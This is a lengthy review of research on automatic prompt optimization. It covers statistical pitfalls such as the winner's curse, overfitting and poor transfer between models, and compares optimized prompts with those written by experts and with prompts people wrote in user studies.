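On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 useless prompts would gain by chance, on average. Of the 36 prompts, 14 significantly raised Gemma's accuracy on whichever answer it handled worse, and 17 significantly lowered it. But they did this mainly by making Gemma more or less likely to call a comment toxic, which trades one kind of error for another. No prompt significantly raised balanced accuracy over the whole test set, and five lowered it.

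The MultiNLI gain passed the same test. On the full test set, without grouping, 15 of the 33 prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt and seven were worse.

### A gain that the worst-group score hides

In the multilingual test, Amharic had the lowest starting score, at 72.1%. One GEPA prompt raised it to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. But the same prompt lowered German from 77.7% to 74.5%, which made German the lowest. The lowest score across languages therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

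The GEPA prompt caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments, while the best one-line edit caught 76% with almost the same rate of false alarms, so the Amharic gain was more than a change in strictness. It is less clear whether the prompt is an improvement overall. The German loss may be due to chance, but no prompt significantly raised balanced accuracy across all six languages together.

Scoring by the worst group also adds noise, because each group contains only part of the test set. On all three tasks, the chance baseline was about three times as high for the worst-group score as for the whole test set. Marchenko and Somov showed the effect by dividing the MultiNLI examples into groups at random. Using the same examples and model answers, they found significant gains for 17 of the 22 optimized prompts with one group and for none with ten.

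### Trying the surviving prompts on other models

Four optimized prompts significantly improved Gemma's scores on the group that started lowest. Marchenko and Somov ran these prompts unchanged on two other models whose accuracy with the starting prompts was about the same as Gemma's. The table gives the change in points on that group, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Prompt | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
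|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, Amharic (first run) | +6.1* | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA, Amharic (second run) | +5.5* | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE, one MultiNLI genre | +3.2* | −3.4* | −3.4* |
| GEPA, the same genre | +3.8* | −2.4* | 0.0 |

None of the gains carried over. Luck in picking the winners can't fully explain this, because a lucky winner's gain should shrink towards zero on a new measurement, but it shouldn't score significantly worse than the starting prompt. The prompts had probably adapted to Gemma's particular errors.

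Other studies found better transfer between models. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 mini, and Lesort and colleagues found that chess prompts helped other models more often than they hurt. Those searches started with very short prompts, so there was still general advice about the task to add. Marchenko and Somov's starting prompts already contained a rule for doubtful cases, so more of the remaining problems may have been specific to Gemma.

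These results don't show that prompt optimization fails in general, because they come from three classification tasks, mostly with one model, and many of the searches were small. For example, APE usually generated only six candidates, and GEPA had at most 12 rounds of reflection. A gain that could be due to chance may also be real. On CivilComments, the best prompt would have needed a gain of about 5 points to be distinguishable from chance, so the test would probably have missed a true improvement of 3 points.

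### Selection bias and overfitting

The winner's curse is a form of selection bias. It makes the reported score too high but doesn't make the prompt worse. If 36 prompts are equally good, the one that scores highest by luck is still as good as the others. Overfitting is a fault in the prompt itself. An optimizer that reads examples can write rules, or even answers, that hold only for those examples, and the resulting prompt may be worse on new inputs than a plainer one. Both problems make the validation score higher than the test score, so the gap between the two scores doesn't reveal the cause.

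In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to tune an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. Its answers and sources were scored from 0 to 1. The training and validation sets had 24 tasks each and the test set had 500, with no topic in more than one set. The score rose by 0.202 on the validation set but only 0.079 on the test set. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, which looks like a clear case of overfitting.

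But those answers hardly helped. On the 24 training questions, the new prompt gained only 0.090, about the same as on the test set, and the agent got about 92% of these questions right with either prompt. The validation tasks also covered different topics, so memorized training answers could have done little to raise the validation score. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small, noisy sample. Their published effect size implies a standard error of about 0.065 for a gain measured on 24 tasks, so the best of six equally good candidates could score up to 0.08 higher by luck. That would account for most of the 0.123 gap.

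The test gain is still good evidence that optimization can work outside classification. Two more searches gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the same 500 tasks, and all three gains were statistically significant.

Overfitting can be severe when an optimizer sees the examples it will be scored on. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports a test accuracy of 95.3% when the optimizer was shown the test examples and 73.4% when it wasn't. In the ordinary runs, the optimizer saw validation examples but not test examples. The 17 prompts it changed gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the test examples. Selection, overfitting or both could explain the difference.

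A separate test set reveals overfitting only if its examples differ from the training data in the ways that matter. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that do well on new examples from the same source but worse on harder or slightly different tasks. Lumer and colleagues separated their sets by topic partly because a random split would have put questions about the same article in both training and test.

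Choosing a prompt by its score on a small validation sample is still better than choosing at random. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), candidates' scores on small validation samples correlated only weakly with their scores on new examples (median 0.20). Even so, the chosen prompt typically beat the average candidate by 1.7 points on examples the search had not used. *ESPO* (2026) tries to choose more reliably among about 10 prompts by resampling 30 validation examples 20 times and taking the prompt that scores highest most often. This may help when prompts have similar scores, but a prompt that did well by chance on those 30 examples will tend to do well on the resamples too.

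Marchenko and Somov also checked whether optimizers were discarding good prompts. In 12 multilingual searches, the best candidate on the test set appeared to be 2.1 points better on average than the prompt the optimizer returned. When they picked the best candidate on one half of the test set and measured it on the other, the advantage disappeared.

### The SIREN protocol

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this data-splitting idea into a reporting protocol called SIREN. After the search ends, the researcher freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a pool of examples that the search never used. The researcher uses a random half of the pool to set each prompt's weight and the other half to measure the weighted average of the prompts' scores. The researcher repeats this with 10 random splits, averages the results, and uses a bootstrap to calculate the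 margin of error.

In a simulation with 500 test questions and equally good prompts, the highest-scoring of 3 prompts appeared 1.5 points better than it was, and the highest-scoring of 50 appeared 4.0 points better. SIREN was never off by more than 0.4 points on average. The winner's curse can also distort comparisons between methods. In the same simulation, when one of two equally good systems had tried 50 prompts and the other 3, the first scored higher 94% of the time.

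The benefit was less clear with real models. On maths and law questions, the winning prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the figure that SIREN aims to estimate, depending on the subject and optimizer. Much of that difference comes from how SIREN weights prompts rather than from luck. With the settings in these tests, a prompt that scores 40% gets only 52.5% of the weight against one that scores 30%, so SIREN reports something close to the average of the shortlist, whereas most developers want to know how well the single best prompt will do. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the winner's plain score and 0.24 for SIREN. Luck had little effect on the winner's score because the shortlists had at most 10 prompts and the test pools had over 1,000 examples.

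A developer who will use only one prompt can skip SIREN and report that prompt's score on an ordinary test set.

### Checking a published gain

Several checks can help readers judge whether a published gain is due to luck and how far it extends, but not whether the metric measures the right thing.

- **Look for reuse of the test set.** If the search or the final choice used any test examples, the score is probably too high.
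- **Count the prompts that the researchers compared on the test set.** This includes prompts from different optimizers and repeated runs. The best chess gain, 7.6 points, was at least twice what luck would be expected to give the best of six optimizers on 559 puzzles.
- **Look at how many answers changed in each direction.** In one of Mitra and Mahmud's tests on legal questions, a new prompt fixed seven answers and broke six, which is what a useless change might do. In a test on following instructions, another prompt fixed 12 and broke two. If fixing and breaking were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time.
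- **For a worst-group gain, ask for three more figures.** They are the gain over the whole test set, the gain for the group that started lowest, and how often the same group stays lowest when the examples are resampled. On CivilComments, it did so less than half the time.
- **Look for repeated searches.** A bootstrap on one finished prompt doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the optimizer ran again.
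- **Look for a test on a second model.** This matters most if the reader plans to use a different model from the one in the paper. Marchenko and Somov's transfer tests cost less than $2.50 per benchmark for each added model.

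## Comparisons with prompts written by experts

An optimized prompt can beat a one-line starting prompt and still do worse than one by a skilled writer, so some studies compare optimized prompts with prompts that people wrote. The results depend heavily on who those people were and how hard they tried. In the early studies, few of the writers were experts trying to get the highest score from a particular model.

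### Early claims

Zhou and colleagues called their method, APE, "human-level" because of a comparison on 24 fairly simple language tasks, such as making a word plural. APE's prompts did at least as well as the human ones on all 24. Leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, APE's prompts averaged 0.810 and the human prompts 0.749. But the human prompts were task descriptions from an existing dataset. People had checked them for correctness but hadn't tuned them for InstructGPT, the model that performed the tasks. APE tried about 50 candidates on InstructGPT and kept the best. A person who could do the same might well have matched APE's scores.

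The human baseline was also weak on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from models. With APE's prompts, over 40% of the answers were both true and informative, compared with 30% for a human prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the human prompt was not carefully chosen. APE could find prompts that scored very high on truthfulness alone, but they led to answers such as "No comment".

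APE was compared with a stronger human-written prompt, "Let's think step by step," which earlier researchers had found worked better than at least eight other human-written phrases. It raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. APE found a longer phrase, which begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the aim is to be sure of the right answer. With this phrase, accuracy reached 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K.

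The human-written phrase "Let's think step by step." accounts for about 95% of the total gain on MultiArith and 93% on GSM8K. APE's search also depended on it. Zhou and colleagues used the phrase to generate worked solutions, kept the ones with correct answers, and then searched for a phrase starting with "Let's" that made those solutions as probable as possible.

Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, compared optimized prompts with "positive thinking" prompts. They combined stock phrases such as "You are highly intelligent." and "This will be fun!" into 60 system messages (standing instructions that a model receives before the question). They tested these on three open models with up to 100 GSM8K questions, and had each model improve its own prompt using DSPy. One winning prompt for Llama2-70B framed the maths as a Star Trek mission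 and had the answer begin with "Captain's Log".

Battle and Gollapudi report that the optimized prompts matched or beat the best hand-written ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, they averaged each prompt's scores on two sets of questions, one of which the optimizer had used in its search. On the other set, the evaluation questions, the best hand-written prompts led in 11 comparisons and tied in one. That lead is probably too large as well, because most of these prompts ranked best of 60 because of their high scores on those same questions. The table gives percent accuracy on the 100 evaluation questions.

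| Model | No system message | Average of the 60 | Best hand-written | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 40 | 43 | 39 |
| Llama2-13B | 47 | 45 | 47 | 46 |
| Llama2-70B | 63 | 66 | 70 | 60 |

The optimized prompts did about as well as an average hand-written one with the two smaller models and somewhat worse with the largest. The Star Trek prompt scored 52% on its 50 evaluation questions, while the same model scored 60% with no system message. Differences of this size on so few questions could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of prompt is better. It also didn't test expert prompts, because the hand-written ones used stock phrases that nobody wrote in response to the models' mistakes.

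In *Revisiting Automated Prompting*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that simple manual prompts scored highest in 13 of 24 comparisons with AutoPrompt's trigger words and a method that trains vectors. The comparisons covered six classification datasets, with 8 to 1,000 labelled examples per class. For each dataset, the team tried four to six manual prompts, most of them adapted from earlier work, and kept the best. For film reviews, a suitable prompt was "It was" followed by a blank.

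Automatic methods did worst when they had little data. With 100 examples per class on one dataset, AutoPrompt scored 42.3% and the manual prompt 74.1%. On film reviews with 1,000 per class, the two scored almost the same. A short English phrase supplies knowledge of the language that a search would otherwise have to extract from the examples. Even the vector method, which started from the manual prompt, scored lower than it in 15 of the 24 cases. But Zhou, Zhao and colleagues also retrained the model's weights with every method, and neither automatic method writes readable instructions, so their results are a poor guide to optimizers such as GEPA.

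### Twenty hours of expert work

A case study in *The Prompt Report* follows one expert, Sander Schulhoff, the survey's lead author, who had written a widely used guide to prompting. He tried to get GPT-4 to detect "entrapment" in posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Entrapment, the feeling that there is no way out of an unbearable situation, is an important sign of a suicidal crisis. Two trained coders had labelled 221 posts. Schulhoff used 121 of them to develop prompts, and his team reserved the other 100 for testing.

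The metric was F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged posts that really show entrapment, and recall (R) is the share of entrapment posts that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Schulhoff worked on his prompt for about 20 hours, in 47 steps. At first, the model gave mental-health advice instead of a label, so he switched to another version of GPT-4. A prompt with a description of entrapment and no examples caught every case, but three-quarters of the posts it flagged were false positives, for an F1 of 0.40. Adding ten labelled posts raised this to 0.45. His best prompt, which scored 0.53, included ten posts with reasoning that the model had generated. Most of his other changes made the results worse.

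Schulhoff got part of that score by accidentally pasting the same email into the prompt twice. The email, from a professor, explained the project's goals. Removing the second copy lowered F1 from 0.53 to 0.45, and removing both lowered it to 0.39. Replacing the names in the email with random ones also lowered it to 0.45. The same prompt's score could vary by 0.04 between runs, so noise alone probably doesn't explain these drops.

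Another of his changes was based on a misunderstanding of the task. To reduce false alarms, Schulhoff told the model to count only posts in which people explicitly said they felt trapped, but clinical experts who had looked at the posts found that entrapment could be implicit. The experts would probably also care more about recall than precision, because missing a person at risk is worse than a false alarm. Schulhoff was an expert in prompting but not in suicide prevention. He and his colleagues consider their most important lesson to be that prompt engineers need to work closely with people who understand the task.

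The team then gave DSPy the description of entrapment and the development posts. DSPy tried different sets of demonstrations over 16 rounds, looking for the highest F1. The team tested the resulting prompt and a version they had edited slightly by hand. The best prompt contained 15 labelled posts and one demonstration with generated reasoning. It had neither the email nor the mistaken instruction. On the test posts, it reached an F1 of 0.548, with recall of 0.952 and precision of 0.385. Those figures fit a model that found 20 of 21 entrapment posts and raised 32 false alarms.

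Schulhoff and colleagues report that this prompt did much better on the test posts than the expert's prompts. The expert's score of 0.53 understates the gap, because it comes from the development posts he used to choose his prompt. They conclude that automatic search combined with human revision worked best. That conclusion rests on one lightly edited prompt and about 21 positive posts. DSPy also used a different version of GPT-4 from the one Schulhoff had chosen, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

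The study covered only one expert and one task, so it can't show how experts usually compare with optimizers, but it does show that an optimizer can save a skilled person many hours of trial and error. However, DSPy avoided the mistaken instruction only because nobody gave it that instruction. It was maximizing F1, which weights precision and recall equally, and choosing a better metric would have required clinical knowledge.

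### Prompts for professional translation

Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk (2026), in *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question*, ran a much larger comparison. They work for Smartling, a translation company, and tested expert prompts on three tasks that such companies do for a living:

- **Glossary insertion.** The model edits a machine translation so that it uses the terms in a glossary.
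- **Translation.** The model translates a text, in some cases with a glossary, a style guide or a similar translated text to help.
- **Quality assessment.** The model decides whether a translation contains an error. If it does, the model gives the type of error, from a list of 15, and one of three levels of severity.

All the source texts were in English, and each test set had roughly 1,000 to 1,250 examples. For each task, the researchers compared an expert prompt without demonstrations, a minimal DSPy prompt, and the minimal prompt after tuning with GEPA. They used five task models.

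For glossary insertion, GEPA started from minimal DSPy prompts that already contained some of the experts' knowledge. Glossaries contain entries that don't fit the context, such as one that gave the German verb for "search" when the text used "search" as a noun. Both the expert prompts and the minimal prompts told the model to ignore unsuitable entries.

On glossary insertion, expert and optimized prompts led to edits of similar quality, judged by closeness to a human version. The optimized prompts got more of the required terms into the text, but the gain was statistically significant only for three models, and only when the researchers split the task into three steps. With GPT-4.1 mini, for example, the optimized three-step system inserted 91% of the terms, compared with 77% for the expert one. With a single prompt for the whole task, the figures were 88% and 86%. Each optimized figure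 is the best of three searches that used different metrics, so it is slightly inflated.

The next table covers the other two tasks, each done with a single prompt. The translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are F1. An asterisk marks a score significantly higher than the next-best score among the three kinds of prompt.

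| Task model | Translation: expert | Translation: optimized | Finding errors: expert | Finding errors: optimized | Error type: expert | Error type: optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.9 | 59.3 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.6 | 56.2 | 0.60* | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.49* |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.8* | 58.5 | 0.64* | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.51* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
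| Qwen3 8B | 46.1 | 47.3 | 0.60* | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Most of the translation differences were not significant. The main exception was Gemini, which did better with the expert prompt. With Qwen3 8B, the minimal prompt scored 48.0, significantly more than the expert prompt and slightly more than the optimized one. Model choice mattered more than prompt choice, since Qwen's best score was over 7 points below the worst score of any other model.

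The results were most clearly split on quality assessment. The expert prompts were best at finding errors with all five models, and the difference was significant with three. The optimized prompts were better at naming the type of error with four models, and the difference was significant with two. For severity, the optimized prompts were significantly better with Gemini and Qwen, while the expert prompt was significantly better with GPT-4.1 mini.

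The metric GEPA used may explain part of this split. It gave 1 point for correctly passing a clean translation, 0 for being wrong about whether there was an error, and 0.5 for correctly reporting an error, plus up to 0.5 more for the type and severity. If a model typically gets half of that extra credit, a correctly reported error is worth 0.75, so reporting one raises the expected score only when the chance of an error is above about 57%. This favours prompts that let doubtful translations pass, which would lower the score for finding errors.

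The two-step systems fit this explanation. In these systems, one prompt only had to find errors, and GEPA tuned it for plain accuracy. The optimized prompts beat the expert ones at finding errors with four of the five models, and all four differences were significant. Even so, an expert prompt that did the whole job in one step had the highest detection score for every model.

Neither kind of prompt made the models good at assessing translation quality. The researchers turned the reported errors into an overall quality score for each translation, and the correlation between the models' scores and the linguists' never exceeded 0.25.

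Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues point out that both GEPA and the expert prompts could have done better. They ran GEPA on its lightest setting, and the expert prompts had no demonstrations and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. No human judged the outputs, so the comparison would miss any improvement that the automatic metrics don't capture. In quality assessment, GEPA also had the advantage of tuning a separate prompt for each target language, while the expert prompt had to work for all six.

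### Who produces the labelled data

Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues call their comparison asymmetric because the optimizer, GEPA, used labelled data and the experts, in principle, needed none. GEPA could draw on the 60% of examples outside the test set, roughly 1,600 for glossary insertion, 1,500 for translation and 1,900 for quality assessment.

Professional linguists had produced the labels, and Smartling's staff had reviewed and corrected them, so the optimized prompts also depended on expert work, but of a different kind. If a linguist took two minutes to mark the errors in each translation, 1,900 translations would take over 60 hours, about three times as long as Schulhoff spent on his prompt. The cost is much lower if the labels already exist. A translation company accumulates human translations through its normal work, but it may have to pay separately for detailed error labels.

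The expert's advantage of not needing labelled examples is smaller in practice than in principle. An expert can write a prompt without them but can't measure how well it works, so a careful company would want a test set in either case. A search can also work with far fewer examples than Smartling had. The experiments in *ESPO* used 100 per task, 70 for finding errors and 30 for choosing among prompts. Labels also stay useful longer than prompts, because when a new model comes out, the company can run the search again on the same examples, while an expert may have to relearn how to prompt it.

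Experts have a different advantage in that they can write rules for cases the examples don't contain. A linguist may know that a certain mistranslation in a medical leaflet would be dangerous, even if it never occurs in the data. Nothing would lead an optimizer that learns only from the examples to add a warning about it.

### Manual prompts for reasoning models

A manual prompt can do worse than a one-line prompt. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested two recent models that reason before they answer. They compared a one-line prompt, a manual prompt written according to standard practice, and a GEPA prompt that started from the one-line version. They used 500 HotpotQA questions, scored by word overlap with the right answer, and 250 competition maths problems from MATH-500. An asterisk marks a significant difference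 from the one-line prompt.

| Test | Task model | One-line | Manual | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 79.4* | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3.8 27B | 82.2 | 79.7* | 82.2 (prompt unchanged) |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8* |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3.8 27B | 82.8 | 86.8* | 90.4* |

On HotpotQA, the manual prompt lowered both models' scores by more than 2 points. The models already gave short, direct answers with the one-line prompt, and the extra instructions only made them worse. GEPA did no better than the one-line prompt, but it could avoid the harm by returning that prompt unchanged, as it did with Qwen when its search found nothing that scored higher on the validation set.

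On the maths problems, GEPA beat the manual prompt by 3.6 points with both models. With DeepSeek, much of its gain over the one-line prompt came from learning how the reference answers were written. For example, GEPA's prompt specified exact values instead of decimals. A person who had studied the scoring rules could have added that instruction too. Giummarra and colleagues did not revise their manual prompt after seeing the errors, so it represents general good practice more than the best an expert could do.

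A manual prompt may be the safer choice for a model that wasn't used in the optimization. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) tuned a prompt with GEPA on DeepSeek V3.2, and it scored 100% on an algebra test and 94.4% on graduate-level science questions with that model. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, hand-written prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored higher than the tuned prompt on both tests, and on GLM 5 they scored higher in algebra. The reported scores are all multiples of 1/36, so each test probably had only 36 questions, in which case a single answer changes a score by almost 3 points.

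### Starting the search from an expert prompt

Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues suggest, but did not test, starting GEPA from an expert prompt, especially for quality assessment, where the expert's and GEPA's prompts had different strengths. *ESPO* includes a similar experiment on seven question-answering, classification and privacy tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the task model. The researchers ran the same optimizers from two sets of starting prompts. One set was deliberately bad. The other defined the task and the output format and warned of one or two known pitfalls, like a draft a competent practitioner might write after a brief look at the task. The table gives average test scores.

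| Starting prompts | No optimization | MIPROv2 | GEPA | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately weak | 31.1 | 44.0 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| Competent drafts | 62.6 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 75.9 |

Starting from the drafts raised scores by 31.5 points without optimization, 21 points with MIPROv2, 1.2 with ESPO, and 0.2 with GEPA. A good first draft matters most when the optimizer is weak or nobody plans to run one. Even when starting from the drafts, GEPA improved scores by 8.5 points and ESPO by 13.3.

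Those drafts were probably some way below expert standard, however. Sonnet 4.5 got 88.6% of the GSM8K problems right with the draft prompt, and GEPA raised this to 96.8%. An expert who read a few dozen of the failures might have fixed many of them. Giummarra and colleagues ran a pilot with a prompt they had tuned by hand. Neither GEPA nor a second optimizer could improve it, so they used one-line starting prompts in the main experiment. Automatic optimization may add little to a prompt that a person has already tuned carefully.

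The averages in *ESPO* also hide differences between tasks. On HoVer, the fact-checking task, GEPA did about 4 points better from the competent draft than from the weak prompt. On PUPA, the privacy task, it did worse from the draft, which scored 48.2 and which GEPA failed to improve. When GEPA started from a prompt that told the model to refuse to answer, it reached 58.8. A decent prompt can be a poor place to start if small edits don't improve it and the search stops before trying something different. This is only one task, though, and another run might have turned out differently.

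*Geist in the Machine* (2026) found that the starting prompt mattered more after optimization. It automatically tuned two prompts for an AI tutor, a basic one and one based on the philosopher Hegel's idea of mutual recognition, in which each side treats the other as a thinking being in its own right. According to an LLM judge, the recognition prompt improved more, which widened the gap between them. The result may differ from *ESPO*'s because tutoring has no answer key. An optimizer can work out what a task requires from a set of maths problems and answers, but scores for tutoring sessions are unlikely to lead it to an idea like Hegel's. If so, expert starting prompts should help most on tasks where the examples reveal least about what people want.

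A developer who has an expert prompt can also start the search from other prompts. EvoPrompt, for instance, begins with a mix of human-written and generated prompts. With GEPA, the developer can run one search from the expert prompt and another from a one-line prompt, then compare the best prompt from each search with the original expert prompt on the same validation examples.

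## Experiments with people writing prompts

Benchmark tests start from prompts already written, so they show little about how well ordinary people write prompts, how quickly people improve, or whether software can make up for a lack of skill. Researchers study these questions by giving people a task and varying the model, the training or the help they get.

### Copying pictures and designing logos

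*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,750 participants in total. The first, in December 2023, had 1,893 people try to reproduce one of 15 target pictures with an image model. The second, in mid-2025, had 1,857 people design a logo for an imaginary organization, such as a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. These counts exclude people who submitted too few prompts, kept repeating one, or skipped the final survey. The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which limited their freedom to pick flattering results.

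Participants had up to 25 minutes to submit at least 10 prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. A random draw gave each person one of three systems:

- DALL·E 2, the older model.
- DALL·E 3, with a hidden instruction that told GPT-4 to leave the user's prompt alone. GPT-4 still made some changes, but far fewer than usual.
- DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt, which was the default for developers who used the model through OpenAI's API.

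Nobody knew which system they had or that GPT-4 might change their prompts.

To score the copies, the researchers made ten images from each prompt and used CLIP, the model that compares images with text, to measure how similar the images were to the target. A second similarity measure gave consistent results. The logos had no target, so GPT-4.1 nano, a language model, compared them in pairs and picked the one that better met the client's description. A statistical model turned nearly 21 million of these comparisons into a score for each logo.

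### Separating the user's contribution from the model's

People using DALL·E 3 did better on both tasks. They wrote prompts about 24% longer than people using DALL·E 2, and they were more likely to refine their last prompt than to start over. The higher scores could therefore have come from the model, the prompts or both.

To separate the model's effect from the prompts' effect, Jahani and colleagues took prompts that people had written for DALL·E 2 and replayed them on DALL·E 3. The writers had never seen DALL·E 3's images, so any improvement must come from the model. The researchers then compared the replayed prompts with those written by DALL·E 3 users. Both sets ran on the same model, so the remaining difference must come from the prompts. The table gives average scores relative to DALL·E 2 users. The two columns use different scales.

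| Who wrote the prompts | Model that ran them | Copying | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 users | DALL·E 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DALL·E 2 users | DALL·E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.748 |
| DALL·E 3 users | DALL·E 2 | +0.0020 | +0.013 |
| DALL·E 3 users | DALL·E 3 | +0.0164 | +0.808 |
| Users with silent rewriting | DALL·E 3 | +0.0069 | +0.834 |

In the copying task, the model accounts for 51% of the gain and the changed prompts for 48%. (The researchers estimated the two shares separately, so the shares don't total exactly 100%.) In the logo task, the model accounts for 92.7% and the prompts for 7.2%, and the prompts' share could easily be due to chance. The copying gain was also small, at about 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 for the logos.

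The claim that users produced half of the copying gain assumes that the model changes first and the prompts second. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020 on DALL·E 2, which may be due to chance, and the switch to DALL·E 3 then adds the other 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Both calculations are valid, but they differ because the new prompts helped mainly on the new model, which could act on the extra detail. A company would have missed about half of the gain if it had upgraded only its model, and most of it if it had improved only its prompts.

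The experiment compares different people, each of whom learned one model from scratch, so no participant moved from one model to the other. Someone with long-standing DALL·E 2 habits might adapt more slowly.

Logo designers lengthened their prompts as much as the copiers did, but their logos improved little. One likely reason is that a logo brief has many good solutions, so a plain prompt can produce one. Another may be the scoring. The researchers had people rate about 19,000 pairs of logos, but on many briefs the raters disagreed, in some cases about as much as if they had chosen at random. The researchers therefore relied on GPT-4.1 nano, so the result shows that more detailed prompts did little to raise that model's scores. A real client might care about details that didn't affect the scores. The analysis also averages over each person's prompts, so it doesn't measure how well people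 choose the best of their ten logos.

### What silent rewriting did

In the copying task, GPT-4's rewriting removed 58% of the gain from DALL·E 3, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. On DALL·E 3, the prompts GPT-4 rewrote scored slightly lower than the old DALL·E 2 prompts did unchanged, so rewriting cancelled roughly everything users had gained by adapting their prompts. GPT-4 often added details or changed phrases in ways that didn't suit copying a particular picture.

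In the logo task, rewriting made no clear difference. The gain over DALL·E 2 was 3.2% larger with rewriting than without it, but the interval ranged from 5.6% smaller to 12.1% larger.

These results are good evidence that a general-purpose rewriter can harm users who want something specific. They are weaker evidence about rewriting in general, because nobody had tuned this rewriter to either task. It couldn't see the target picture and wasn't told that the user was trying to copy one. A rewriter told to preserve every detail and add none might have done no harm. Participants also couldn't work around changes they didn't know about, whereas many current products let users read the rewritten prompt or turn the feature off. The experiment also didn't test a prompt optimizer.

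The exact percentages apply to one upgrade between two image models that are now old. The interface also generated each image from scratch, so a user couldn't ask for the same picture with a darker sky. Conversational image tools allow such corrections, which may make the first prompt matter less.

### Who gained from the better model

The upgrade to DALL·E 3 raised low scores more than high ones. In the copying task, the estimated gain was about 0.021 at the 10th percentile of scores and 0.011 at the 90th. In the logo task, the estimated gains were 1.07 and 0.55. Most of this narrowing came from the change of model, since replaying old prompts on DALL·E 3 also raised low scores more than high ones. The gain from changed prompts didn't vary significantly between low and high scores, so there is no sign that only the best prompt writers benefited from adapting their prompts.

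Jahani and colleagues had predicted the levelling, at least for tasks with a ceiling, from a simple formula for the quality of a result:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort they put into the prompt. Each unit of effort reduces the user's payoff by k, so the user chooses x to maximize Q − kx, which gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs). Suppose k is 0.05 and two users have skills of 0.5 and 1. With a model of capability 0.4, they reach qualities of 0.75 and 0.875. Doubling the model's capability raises these to 0.875 and about 0.94, which halves the gap, because the better user was already close to the maximum of 1.

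The formula does less well at explaining why users changed their prompts. It implies that the best amount of effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs). When effort is a small burden, as the researchers assume, this amount falls as the model improves. The more skilled user in the example would cut their effort from 5.2 units to 3.5. Changed prompts would then reduce the gain from a better model, but in fact they accounted for about half of it. The 2025 preprint of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* says that effort rises with the model's capability, while the journal version says only that it may change. The measured results don't depend on the formula, but they still need a better explanation. Perhaps people write more when they can see that the model uses what they write.

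### Refining prompts without right answers

According to MIT Sloan, a business school whose researchers took part in the study, the copying experiment shows that people can quickly get better at prompting without instruction. But the participants had unusually good feedback, because the target picture stayed on the screen next to their attempts. Someone who wants a model to sort customer comments has no correct answers to compare the output with unless they first sort some comments themselves.

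*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested what happens when people write prompts without an answer key. The researchers asked 20 people, nearly all of them graduate students who knew LLMs well, to write a prompt that would make GPT-4o rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale as they would themselves. Participants wrote a prompt, looked at GPT-4o's ratings for 10 or 50 tweets, revised the prompt, and repeated this at least four times. They rated 50 new tweets by hand only after they had finished revising, and the researchers used each person's ratings to score every prompt that person had written.

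Average accuracy was 54.2% with the first prompt and 55.3% after four revisions. Nine people improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same. Each tweet counted for 2 percentage points, so many of the individual changes may be noise, as one would also expect if the revisions had no real effect. The later prompts even had an advantage, because participants made the answer key at the end, after any change in their criteria.

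They were nevertheless very satisfied. On a seven-point scale, they gave the tool an average of 6.4 for helping them improve their prompts.

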